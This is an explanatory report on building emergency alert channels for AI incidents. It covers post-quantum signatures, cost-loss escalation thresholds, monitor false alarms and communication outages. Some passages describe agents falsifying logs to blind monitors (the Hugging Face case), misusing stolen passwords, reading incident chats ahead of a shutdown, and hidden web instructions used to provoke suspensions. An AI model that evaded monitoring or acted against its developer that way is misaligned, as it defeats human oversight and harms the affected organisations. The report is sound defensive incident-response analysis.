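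During 2026 AI systems found weaknesses in both older and newer cryptographic methods. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no product in use, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK experimental. An emergency channel should therefore use finished standards rather than promising candidates.

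A result published on 30 November bears more directly on the choice because it concerns ML-DSA itself. An internal version of Claude found a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the related standard for encryption, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The attack is useless in practice because it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' weakest settings. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers, found that the attack gave ordinary computers no new way to break widely used lattice methods. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether they could ever make it practical. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*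 (Otto, 2026).

The older methods are a more urgent concern. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but called for quick upgrades. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some methods that protect the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, and to finish the critical ones earlier.

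Neither the companies nor the government has named the weakened methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance is for operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites use widely. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common form of ECDSA. Google did not say that anyone had broken P-256, so any connection with the secret findings is a guess. But the decision matters for emergency channels, because many hardware tokens and the secure chips in phones sign with P-256.

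Some of the public alarm went too far. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts agreed there was no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's lattice results, remained confident in its standards, and advised organisations to start with their most critical systems. An emergency channel is one of those, and it is easier to convert than most systems because it has few users and sends few messages.

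Signatures are less vulnerable than encryption to attacks developed later. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once someone breaks the encryption method, perhaps ten years later. A forger has to break the signature method while recipients still accept the key, because breaking the signature on a long-expired alert gains the forger nothing.

Digital signatures also need weaker assumptions than public-key encryption. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI has become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing replacements. Green makes an exception for the cases where AI undermines all the hard problems or "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is a hypothetical world where public-key encryption is impossible, but signatures still work because functions such as hashes are hard to reverse. The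 simplest signature design uses two secret random numbers for each bit of a message's hash. The sender publishes the hashes of all these numbers beforehand, then signs by revealing one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. To sign a different message, a forger would have to reverse a hash to find the numbers the sender kept secret. Each set of numbers can be used for only one message, so SLH-DSA organises a very large number of sets under a single public key.

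Given the 2026 results, a new channel should not rely on RSA or ECDSA alone. The review group advises organisations to use the highest security level their systems support and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. For an emergency alert, this could mean requiring the recipient to check two signatures, one from ML-DSA, which is based on lattices, and one from SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions. A forger would then have to break both schemes. The drawback is that a fault in either program would make a genuine alert fail the check, which is another reason to keep the printed cards.

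Signature size is a problem only on slow links. An ECDSA signature with P-256 takes up 64 bytes, an ML-DSA signature between about 2,400 and 4,600, and an SLH-DSA signature between about 8,000 and 50,000. The difference is trivial over the internet, but even the smallest ML-DSA signature would take 37 seconds to send at the speed of the American broadcast tones, and is too long to read out over the telephone. On such links, organisations that already share a secret key could use a message authentication code, a short check value (often 16 or 32 bytes) that both sides can calculate from the text and the key. Quantum computers pose little threat to it. However, either side could have produced the code, so it cannot prove to an outsider who sent the message.

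Threshold schemes that produce one joint signature are less ready for the move to post-quantum cryptography. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists a lattice-based one, LaTSEC, among the candidates that NIST is still considering. The slides also describe using AI models to write working code for LaTSEC and two related schemes in one or two weeks each. Working code does not show that a scheme can withstand years of attacks, as HAWK's designers found. For now, collecting separate ML-DSA signatures from two or three people is safer.

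The tokens may be the hardest part to change. NSA warns that signature methods built into hardware can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and advises buyers to look for enough memory and processing power to support future methods. A developer that bought P-256 tokens for its duty officers last year may have to replace all of them. It should practise the replacement on an ordinary weekday, including getting each cloud provider and supplier to accept the new public keys.

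## How certain should a sender be before raising the alarm?

A signature shows who sent an alert, but the sender must first decide whether the evidence is good enough to send one. Weather forecasters have studied the same decision for about a century, and their standard answer is the cost–loss rule.

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent, and p the probability that the danger is real. Someone who acts pays C either way. Someone who does nothing loses L if the danger is real, which averages out at p × L. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

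p > C / L

For example, if salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving it unsalted on an icy night costs $5,000 in accidents, the town should salt it whenever the chance of ice is above 20%.

### Three actions, three thresholds

Suppose an AI developer suspects that its agents hold a hospital supplier's passwords and is considering three actions. The figures below are invented and include harm to patients and customers as well as lost money.

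| Action | Cost of acting | Loss that acting would prevent | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone the supplier's duty officer | $2,000 | $2 million | 0.1% |
| Suspend the model | $5 million | $50 million | 10% |
| Warn the public | $60 million | $100 million | 60% |

Even a small chance that the alarm is real justifies the call, because it takes a few people an hour and lets the supplier cancel the passwords. The call would be worth making even if 998 of every 1,000 turned out to be unnecessary.

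A public warning costs far more because people would buy medicines they don't need, miss appointments and overload hospital telephones. It also prevents relatively little harm here, since the supplier and the hospitals can do most of what is needed. But if the agents had altered the doses printed on labels, patients could protect themselves by not taking the tablets. The warning might then prevent $2 billion of harm, and the threshold would fall to 3%.

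Rough estimates are good enough for deciding whether to make the telephone call. If the call cost ten times as much, the threshold for making it would still be only 1%. The decision to issue a public warning is much more sensitive to errors in the estimates. At a cost of $110 million instead of $60 million, the warning would do more harm than good even if the developer were certain of the danger.

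The rule works only if whoever decides counts everyone's costs. A developer pays for suspending its own model, while much of the harm from leaving it running falls on others. A developer that would bear only $10 million of the $50 million loss, and cared only about its own money, would wait until it was 50% sure before suspending the model. Its lawyers might also put the cost of telling a stranger "our agents have your passwords" well above $2,000.

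The rule also minimises the average loss over many decisions, which may not be the right aim for a rare disaster. Stephenson, who studies warnings of extreme hazards, derives formulas for both the average and the spread of the total loss. An organisation that could not survive a single very large loss has reason to act at a lower probability than the rule sets.

Some events are so dangerous that a sender should report them without estimating a probability. Under the World Health Organization's rules, governments must report even one case of smallpox. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose similar treatment for three kinds of AI incident: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. They would escalate these to other countries before anyone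 had confirmed harm, because there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. Requiring that harm be likely makes sense for a full international response, but a private telephone call is worth making even when harm is unlikely.

### Why most flagged signals are not real

To use the rule, the sender has to estimate p, and a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to it. Suppose a monitor reads the agents' logs and one signal in 1,000 comes from a real incident. The monitor flags 95% of the real signals and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 signals, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so a flagged signal is real only about 9% of the time.

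| Signals | Real | Not real | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the log monitor | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Also flagged by an independent network monitor of the same quality | about 90 | about 10 | 90% |

With the invented figures above, a 9% chance easily justifies the telephone call but is slightly too low for a suspension and far too low for a public warning. If a network traffic monitor also flags the signal, the chance rises to about 90%, which justifies all three.

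If the developer waits for both monitors to flag an incident, it will miss about 10 of the 100 real incidents instead of 5. It should therefore make the call after one flag and use the network monitor to decide whether to go ahead with the suspension.

The 90% figure also requires the monitors' errors to be independent. When the log monitor flags a harmless signal, the network monitor must still have only a 1% chance of flagging it too. Two monitors that read the same logs will not meet this condition, because an odd but innocent entry that triggers one will often trigger the other. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, a signal flagged by both would be real only about 15% of the time. Both would also miss the same incidents if an agent had falsified the log, as some agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. Two monitors built on the same AI model may fail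 in the same ways even when they read different records.

Nobody knows how many signals are real in practice, and the chance that a flag is real depends heavily on that number. If one in 10,000 signals were real, a single flag would be real less than 1% of the time. Developers can improve their estimates by recording false alarms and missed incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that they do this, decide how many of each they will tolerate, and recalibrate their monitors at regular intervals and after every model update. However, the count of missed incidents will always be too low because it includes only those discovered later.

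Several weak signals can together justify an alert even if none would alone. Gomez and colleagues suggest assessing incidents together when they share a root cause, as European rules already require banks to do with computer failures. This would help a developer whose teams had each seen one oddity that looked harmless. It would also help prevent the developer from counting five flags from one misconfigured server as five separate pieces of evidence.

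### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

The cost–loss rule treats each alert separately, but a false alarm may make people less likely to respond to later alerts. Roulston and Smith analysed this problem for weather warnings by adding the probability q that the recipient acts on a warning, which makes the average saving from a warning q × (pL − C). The threshold stays the same if q is constant, but if false alarms reduce q, the sender has to count that reduction as part of the harm from each false alarm.

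Suppose one needless call made the supplier's night operator one percentage point less likely to act on a later real warning worth $2 million. That would add $20,000 to the cost of the call and raise its threshold from 0.1% to about 1%. The sender should still call at 9%. The case for the public warning might be much weaker, because a needless one could lose the trust of millions of people at once.

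Most of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which were false alarms in the years before 2015. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 severe weather events. They compared what people had done with their county's false-alarm ratio (the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

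But the people interviewed did not seem to notice the false alarms. About 65% rated them as very rare, although more than half of the warnings had been false in most of the counties. Their impressions of how often false alarms happened also did not predict what they did, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have changed their behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution. The sample is also limited, because the 804 interviews cover only 17 events and only 11% of the households sampled responded. The counties with more false alarms may also have differed in other ways.

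*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter, compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 onwards and found more deaths and injuries where the false-alarm ratio was higher. Casualty figures are not distorted by faulty memories, but they do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

Other field studies, of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, mostly concluded that people did not stop responding to warnings after false alarms. Later surveys of about 4,100 people in twelve southeastern states, published in 2019, found that the share of local warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 44% said they would be more critical of the next warning, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen to it and follow directions. The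 surveys might have missed a real effect because the share of false alarms was very high in nearly all the counties, averaging about 87%, which left few places with reliable warnings for comparison.

Experiments can vary the rate of false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided whether to salt a town's roads on 60 imaginary nights, with the same costs as in the example above. A computer advised them, and the experimenters varied how high the chance of ice had to be before the computer recommended salting.

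| Chance of ice needed for advice to salt | Share of those warnings that were false | Icy nights without a warning, out of 18 | Trust in the forecast, from 1 to 6 | Average expected cost of a student's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Students who received the most false alarms trusted the forecast least and made the worst decisions. But cutting false alarms helped only up to a point. With the 40% threshold, the computer failed to warn of most icy nights, and students followed its advice less than with the 20% or 30% threshold. The share of warnings that were false ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment provides little evidence about a channel on which, say, one alert in twenty is false.

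*Weathering Climate Change* found a similar effect among farmers playing a decision game based on weather forecasts. Those who had experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecast service.

False alarms probably do reduce responses, but the field evidence is too mixed to show reliably by how much. This risk is a reason to be careful with public warnings and to keep improving the detectors. It is a weak reason to withhold a private alert that takes little effort, because the students in the salting experiment also followed the advice less when it missed most of the icy nights.

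### Are professional responders different?

False alarms should do less damage with a duty officer than with a householder. The officer has training, written instructions and an employer who expects an answer, and can ask the sender afterwards what went wrong. Being able to ask may matter a good deal, because people mean different things by a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define one, 41% described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true, while 35% described a warning issued without good cause. An explanation can show the recipient that an alert which seemed unjustified was a reasonable prediction. Tornado forecasters have no routine way to explain a false alarm to householders, but a developer can telephone the supplier the next morning.

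Professionals also receive many more alerts. A family may hear a few tornado warnings a year, while a security engineer may see dozens of automated alerts in one shift. In laboratory studies, people monitoring equipment responded more slowly when a smaller share of the alarms was real. Even if a rule requires someone to answer every alert within ten minutes, that person may not look at it carefully.

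*Co-designing drug alerts for health and community workers* surveyed workers in the Australian state of Victoria about warnings of dangerous street drugs, and 77% wanted alerts as soon as the information was available. In the study's workshops, however, participants worried that too many alerts would make important ones seem less urgent and lead people to stop reading them. The study did not measure what workers did after a false alarm. For AI incidents, a developer would learn more by recording how quickly its own duty officers respond after one, two or five false alarms than by relying on the tornado studies.

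### Saying how sure the sender is

A sender can issue a graded alert instead of choosing between an alarm and silence. The alert states how confident the sender is, what the evidence is, and when the next update will come. This helps because recipients differ in what they would lose by acting or by waiting. At a 9% chance of danger, the supplier should cancel two passwords, but a hospital might be right not to change its deliveries yet. A sender who only says "act now" in effect decides for both without knowing what either would lose.

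A scale for alerts to the hospital supplier could look like this:

| Grade | Evidence | Chance that the danger is real | What the supplier should do without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | One monitor has flagged the agents | About 1 in 10 | Cancel the named passwords and check recent orders |
| Likely | Independent records agree | About 9 in 10 | Also stop automatic orders from those accounts |
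| Confirmed | Someone has seen the agents use the passwords | Near certainty | Also switch the affected hospitals to manual deliveries |

Experiments support giving both a probability and a recommendation. In LeClerc and Joslyn's study, adding the chance of ice to the advice lowered the average cost of a decision from $1,052 to $1,002 and increased trust. Raising the threshold for advice from 20% to 30%, without showing the chance of ice, made no significant difference. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment with a similar game, found that a firm recommendation to take unusual precautions is hurt more by false alarms because it sounds certain. Giving both the recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster reached the recommendation did not substitute well for the probability.

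The sender should give evidence that the recipient can check, like the account names in the 02:00 alert. In *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings*, Smith, Grant and Thomas (2022) sent 80 people simulated phone alerts that varied in certainty, severity and urgency. The participants welcomed the alerts but wanted a clear location and accurate information that they could verify.

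Grades of certainty may invite delay. A tired operator who reads "possible" may decide to wait for "likely", and a sender who fears blame may choose the lowest grade. An earlier version of the road-salting experiment offers some evidence for this worry. Participants who saw that the chance of ice was about 20% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice at that probability. They took the low number as a reason to risk not salting. When advice on whether to salt appeared alongside the number, participants made fewer errors overall.

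A lower grade can also reach fewer people. *Tornadoes Without Warning* describes a day when the local forecasting office issued thunderstorm warnings with tags such as "tornado possible" and "destructive damage", but no tornado warning. The warning tagged "destructive damage" went to phones as an emergency alert. Someone who relies on the loudest type of alert could easily miss a danger that appears only as a tag on a quieter one.

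The best answer to the objection is to attach a step to every grade, as in the table above, so that "possible" never means "do nothing yet". Every alert should go to the duty officer by the same route, whatever its grade. The sender should write "cancel the passwords now; next update at 03:00", because "next update at 03:00" alone sounds like permission to wait.

At a workshop described in *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*, one participant proposed green, yellow and red alert levels that would intensify as a danger grew. These could work for an incident in which agents gather access over several weeks, but they would be less useful once agents were copying stolen data, when the sender might have time for only one message. The same participant reported a view from an earlier workshop in Japan that authorities should send alerts even if they turn out to be a "swing and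 miss".

### Alarms that an attacker wants people to raise

The calculations so far assume that mistakes happen by chance, but an attacker can cause them on purpose, for example by flooding the channel. Suppose the log monitor checks its 100,000 signals over a month, and somebody adds 5,000 harmless signals designed to trigger it. The number of flags rises from 1,094 to 6,094, and the share that are real falls from 9% to under 2%. If the staff have time to investigate only 500 flags and pick them at random, they will look at about eight of the 95 real ones.

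The attacker can also provoke a shutdown without forging any message. An instruction hidden on a web page could make a developer's agents behave suspiciously in front of a monitor. The developer's duty officer would then send a properly signed alert, and the developer might suspend its model. A rival could do this in the week of a product launch, and an extortionist could threaten to do it every night. The attacker has to plant less evidence if the threshold for suspension is lower.

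To defend against flooding, the channel should keep a separate queue for organisations whose keys are in the directory, and strictly limit the number of reports only for strangers. If every sender had a limit, an attacker could get around it by using hundreds of accounts, while an honest cloud provider that finds stolen passwords for 300 customers could reach its limit just when its reports matter most. The channel should group similar reports from strangers rather than delete the excess, since the first victim to notice an incident may well be a stranger. None of this stops a flood of signals from the developer's own agents, which arrive through a trusted monitor.

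Penalties for false alarms would deter some abuse, but they would also deter honest people with weak evidence, whose calls are worth having. The channel's operators could reasonably suspend a member that lied and leave honest mistakes unpunished.

Reversible first steps are a better defence against provoked shutdowns because they do less harm if the alarm is false. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* compares them to circuit breakers, which cut a connection quickly and are easy to reset. Suppose the developer could pause its agents for 20 minutes at a cost of $100,000 while someone checked the network monitor. On the figures used earlier, suspending the model after every flag from the log monitor would lose about $0.7 million per flag on average, after counting the harm prevented. Pausing first, then suspending only if the network monitor confirmed the flag, would gain about $3.6 million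 per flag. This assumes that the pause stops the harm completely and that the check takes 20 minutes.

An attacker who can trigger one pause can probably trigger many. A 20-minute pause every hour adds up to eight hours a day. If the developer ignored the monitor after the third pause, the attacker could trigger three pauses and then start the real attack. It would be safer to keep pausing, limit each pause to the agents involved where possible, and send a senior engineer to look for the cause.

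Restarting should require more evidence than pausing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that circuit breakers suit accidents, which stop once the connection between the systems is broken. Against an adversary that adapts, it recommends escalating step by step and holding each step until responders are confident that they have contained the adversary. The developer may not know in the first 20 minutes which kind of incident it has. It can start with a pause in either case, but an automatic restart would return the agents' access even if they were working against the developer.

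Steps that cannot be undone, such as wiping machines that hold the only records of the incident, should wait for confirmation from a source the attacker is unlikely to control. The cost–loss rule supports this, because once the agents have stopped, wiping the machines a few minutes earlier prevents little further harm. Public warnings also cannot be undone, and they can often wait for the same reason. They should not wait when the harm no longer depends on the agents. If altered orders are already on delivery vans, for example, pausing the agents will not stop the vans, so the hospitals need a warning while the developer is still checking.

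## What keeps people in contact when ordinary systems fail?

A developer that has decided to warn a hospital supplier at night still needs a working channel. The usual precaution is redundancy, a second channel in case the first fails. A second channel is worth having, but it protects less than people expect if one event can disable both.

### The arithmetic of a second channel

Suppose that a company's email and telephones are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for

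0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time

That is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as damage to a cable that carries both. The shared cause disables both channels 0.1% of the time, and their other failures still occasionally overlap by chance:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11% of the time

The company is now out of contact for about nine and a half hours a year, some eleven times as long. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several channels that people had counted as independent.

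| Channels | Time with no channel, if failures are independent | Time with no channel, if a tenth of failures hit all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |
| Two | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| Three | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |

A third channel that uses the same cable would save the company only about 40 minutes a year. Halving the failures that the first two share would save more than four hours, so the company should find out what its channels have in common before it buys another.

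These figures are averages over a year, so they can understate how often the channels would fail during an AI incident. Agents with administrator access could lock the email accounts and redirect the office phones on the same night. If they did that in one in five incidents, both channels would fail together in at least 20% of incidents, however reliable they were on ordinary days.

### What failed, and for whom

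| Outage | What the channels shared | Who lost contact | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | The network linking its data centres | Users and Facebook's own staff | More than seven hours |
| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | One core network for mobile and fixed services | More than 12 million customers and Rogers' own staff | About 26 hours |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | The address record of one database service in Virginia | Some users of Signal, Slack and Zoom, and callers to some companies | About 14 and a half hours, in stages |
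| CodeRED, November 2025 | One vendor's alerting platform | Local governments in many US states and their residents | At least two weeks in one Minnesota county |
| Everbridge, June 2026 | The web interface of one vendor's alerting platform | City and county alerting staff | About 17 hours |
| US air traffic control, November 2026 | One network for voice, radar and flight data | 17 of 22 regional control centres, which had unstable service | Almost five hours |

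Facebook's outage began when a maintenance command accidentally disconnected its data centres. Facebook (2021) explained that a checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug. The servers that direct other computers to Facebook then withdrew from the internet, as they were designed to do when they lost their connection to the data centres. This broke many of the tools engineers would have used for repairs. The out-of-band network that the company kept for such emergencies also failed.

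Employees also lost company email and internal chat, and their digital badges no longer opened office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). One employee told NBC News, in remarks reprinted by The ISP Column (2021), that staff could not get into other companies' tools either. This was probably because they logged in to those tools through Facebook's own systems. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures against intruders delayed them too. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes put the outage at more than seven hours. Facebook considered the delay an acceptable tradeoff for better security on ordinary days. That is reasonable for the locks on a data centre, but it does not explain why the engineers' communication channels had to depend on the network they were repairing.

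Rogers had the same problem nine months later. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that a configuration error had crashed the core network within minutes. Staff relied on Rogers for phone and internet service, so the people managing the incident could hardly talk to one another during the first hours. The company had to send SIM cards from rival carriers to its remote sites. Engineers could not read the failed machines' error logs at first and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

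Rogers took hours to warn some of the other organizations that needed to know. Its chief technology officer reached the two main rival carriers at 6:00, just over an hour after the failure, but the company did not notify the operators of the 911 network until 8:39. It warned the distributor of Canada's public alerts at 11:19, almost two hours after the distributor had contacted Rogers in response to news reports.

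During the Rogers outage, many customers could not call 911 through other carriers because Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, and their phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to a working network. A partial failure can also delay people more than a complete one, because they may keep redialling when they should try another channel. An emergency plan should set a point for giving up on a channel, such as when no person has answered after five minutes.

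In Amazon's case, the redundancy caused the fault. Three copies of a program updated the address records of a central database service, so that the others could carry on if one failed. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* explains that one copy, running late, replaced a new record with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old record because it was out of date, leaving the service with no address. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but services that depended on the database took until the next afternoon to recover.

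During Amazon's cloud outage, Signal was down for some people, as its president, Meredith Whittaker, confirmed (Gizmodo, 2025). Zoom meetings also failed and Slack messages would not send, according to McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025). Responders who planned to move from Slack to Signal in an emergency could have found both unavailable. Companies that ran their call centres on Amazon's cloud also had trouble with ordinary telephone calls, and some callers heard a busy tone or silence.

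Whittaker hoped the outage would make people see the risk of relying on a few large providers, according to The National (2025). The newspaper also quotes a note that X users attached to a US senator's call to break up the big technology companies. In the note, they attributed many of the failures to services that had depended on a single Amazon region. Amazon's account partly supports Whittaker. For about an hour and a half, customers of one data service could not use their ordinary credentials in any region, even if they had chosen one outside Virginia, because the service looked up user groups there.

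Amazon customers could not open a support case for almost three hours. The support centre moved to another region as planned, but a system holding account details wrongly reported that legitimate customers should not have access. The designers had prepared for that system not responding, but not for it returning incorrect responses.

### When the fallback belongs to the same vendor

American towns and counties used CodeRED to call and text residents in emergencies. A ransomware group says it broke into the vendor's systems on 1 November 2025 and encrypted files on 10 November, after ransom talks failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*. Communities around St. Louis could no longer use the service to send tornado warnings to phones (Dissent, 2025, *Cyberattack disables Onsolve Code Red emergency alert system across St.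 Louis region*). The vendor launched a replacement using backups from March, so some residents' accounts were missing.

The obvious fallback was FEMA's gateway, which sends alerts to phones and broadcasters without CodeRED. Kerr County, Texas, told residents to expect alerts by this route (*CodeRED emergency notification system experiencing outage*). But in Beltrami County, Minnesota, the emergency manager announced that agencies using CodeRED had lost access to the gateway too (Muller, 2025, in *CodeRED Decommissioned*). Revoking their access was a sensible precaution, because intruders inside the platform might have been able to send alerts in the counties' names. However, Beltrami then had to ask the state to send its phone alerts, which took longer.

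Washington, D.C., was better placed when Everbridge, another alerting platform, went down on 26 June 2026. The city could not use the platform to text or email residents who had signed up, but it could still send emergency alerts to every phone in an area, according to Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026). A pro-Iranian group took credit for the outage and claimed to have prevented all urgent alerts, which was untrue in Washington. Everbridge's own notice, quoted in IsDown's *Service disruption* (2026), described the problem as limited to customers' connections to the interface, but officials who need that interface to send a message cannot send one without a connection.

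### The air traffic failure of November 2026

The largest recent case affected air traffic controllers rather than the public's telephones. On 13 November 2026, network instability spread across most of the Federal Aviation Administration's regional control centres, and the government stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. The network's operator, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router and said that moving one line from copper to fibre had made the conflict worse and flooded the system with messages (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The agency's head blamed a bad installation of a new router, combined with a flaw in a fibre line (Associated Press, 2026, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*).

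Controllers still had some working systems. Airways' *How the FAA’s Communications Backbone Connects U.S. Air Traffic Control* explains that the stop was a precaution, and that a single fault can disrupt voice, radar and flight data because one network carries all three. Like the Rogers failure, this one happened while engineers were modernising the network. An organisation that is replacing part of its emergency channel should keep the old part running unchanged until the new one has worked for some time.

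Unrelated failures can coincide too. Microsoft 365, which includes the Outlook email service, failed for a day in the same week, and the NSA's internal communications network had an outage the week after. Skinner (2026) reports in *Major Cities Update Emergency Advice as Mass Outages, Weather Events Hit US* that officials said the incidents were separate.

### Fallbacks and what they depend on

Priority telephone service moves an approved user's call ahead of others when the lines are crowded. In the United States, CISA runs one such service for landlines, which users reach with a PIN, and one for mobile phones. Neither works if the network has failed, as Rogers' network did. Organisations must also enrol beforehand and remember to use the service, which Hawaii's officials apparently did not do during the false missile alert.

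A second phone on another carrier, with a messaging account that has its own password, is probably the best value. Rogers has given everyone on its incident teams backup communications from other providers. The arrangement can still fail for simple reasons, such as a flat battery or a log-in code sent to a company email account that nobody can open.

Satellite phones work without local masts and cables, but they need a charged battery, a paid account and usually a clear view of the sky. A satellite call to an ordinary number still depends on the ordinary telephone network, so both parties should have satellite phones. A single attack or fault can also cut off many satellite users at once. In February 2022 an attack disabled tens of thousands of Viasat satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine, and in July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours.

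Shortwave radio can cross an ocean with no equipment between the two stations, because the upper atmosphere bends the signal back to the ground. It requires an aerial and a trained operator. Anyone can listen, and a solar flare can block the signal for an hour or more. A national cyber authority might reasonably keep a station, but a hospital supplier would do better to buy a second mobile phone.

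A printed contact list needs no power or log-in, but it starts going out of date once printed. For each person, it should give phone numbers on two carriers and name a deputy. The list also has to be kept where night staff can reach it if their badges stop working.

When every line is down, people can carry messages in person. During a nationwide Verizon outage in January 2026, some users could not call 911. AlertDC's *Final Update* (2026) advised people who still had trouble to use another carrier or a landline, or go to the nearest police or fire station. A courier would be useful between a developer and a data centre in the same city. Facebook's engineers found that getting into a data centre could take a while, so the data centre should know in advance whom to expect and how to check their identity.

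### Leaving the company's email and chat

Responders to a network intrusion stop using email and chat even when both still work, because the intruder may be reading them. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* advises organisations to coordinate by telephone or other out-of-band means when they isolate machines, so that attackers do not learn they have been noticed. An attacker who finds out may spread further or start destroying data before the responders are ready.

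Attackers look for their victims' conversations about them. In 2023 the FBI and CISA warned that the criminal group Scattered Spider searched victims' Slack, Teams and email for discussion of the intrusion, and often joined the calls where staff were planning their response. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had read the email of some of its senior leaders and security staff, apparently at first to find out what the company knew about them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also held credentials for its internal messaging platform.

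In the 02:00 case, agents that saw the planned shutdown time in the company chat could use the hospital supplier's passwords before the shutdown. But if responders move to another channel, colleagues who don't know about the move may keep posting their findings in the old chat, and disappearing messages would destroy the record investigators need later. One responder should keep notes on a separate device, and another should telephone anyone missing from the new channel.

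### Which fallbacks work if responders lose trust in a supplier?

The agents may have compromised a service that many channels share. The most important shared services are the cloud provider, the identity service (which checks staff log-ins for many programs) and any AI assistant that can read messages or listen to calls.

| Fallback | Cloud provider under suspicion | Identity service under suspicion | AI assistant under suspicion |
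|---|---|---|---|
| Priority telephone call | Usable unless either side's telephones run in that cloud | Usable with a PIN kept on paper | Usable if no program is transcribing the call |
| Emergency phone and messaging account | Usable if the messaging service runs elsewhere | Usable if the account has its own password | Usable if the phone has no assistant |
| Satellite phone or shortwave radio | Usable between two such sets | Usable | Usable |
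| Printed contact list | Usable | Usable | Usable if a person checked the numbers |
| Courier | Usable | Usable if the doors do not need the company's badges | Usable |

In an AI incident, responders may ask the cloud provider to suspend the developer's account to stop the agents. If the developer's chat or telephone system runs in that account, the suspension will also cut off the responders. The developer should check for this before anyone calls the provider, and move everyone to another channel first.

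AI assistants are easy to overlook because they are built into other products. A meeting program may automatically invite one to take notes, then email the transcript to everyone on the call. The assistant may run on the same model as the agents under investigation. Responders can still use AI to search logs, but they should run it on separate machines and keep it out of the channel where they agree on what to do.

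### More channels give a forger more choice

A channel that helps an honest sender get through may also help an impostor. Suppose a forger has a 2% chance of getting a false message through any one channel, and the supplier acts on a message from any of its three channels. If the chances are independent, a forger who tries all three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. In practice the forger would try the weakest channel first, which is often the fallback because staff rarely use it and know least about what a normal message on it looks like.

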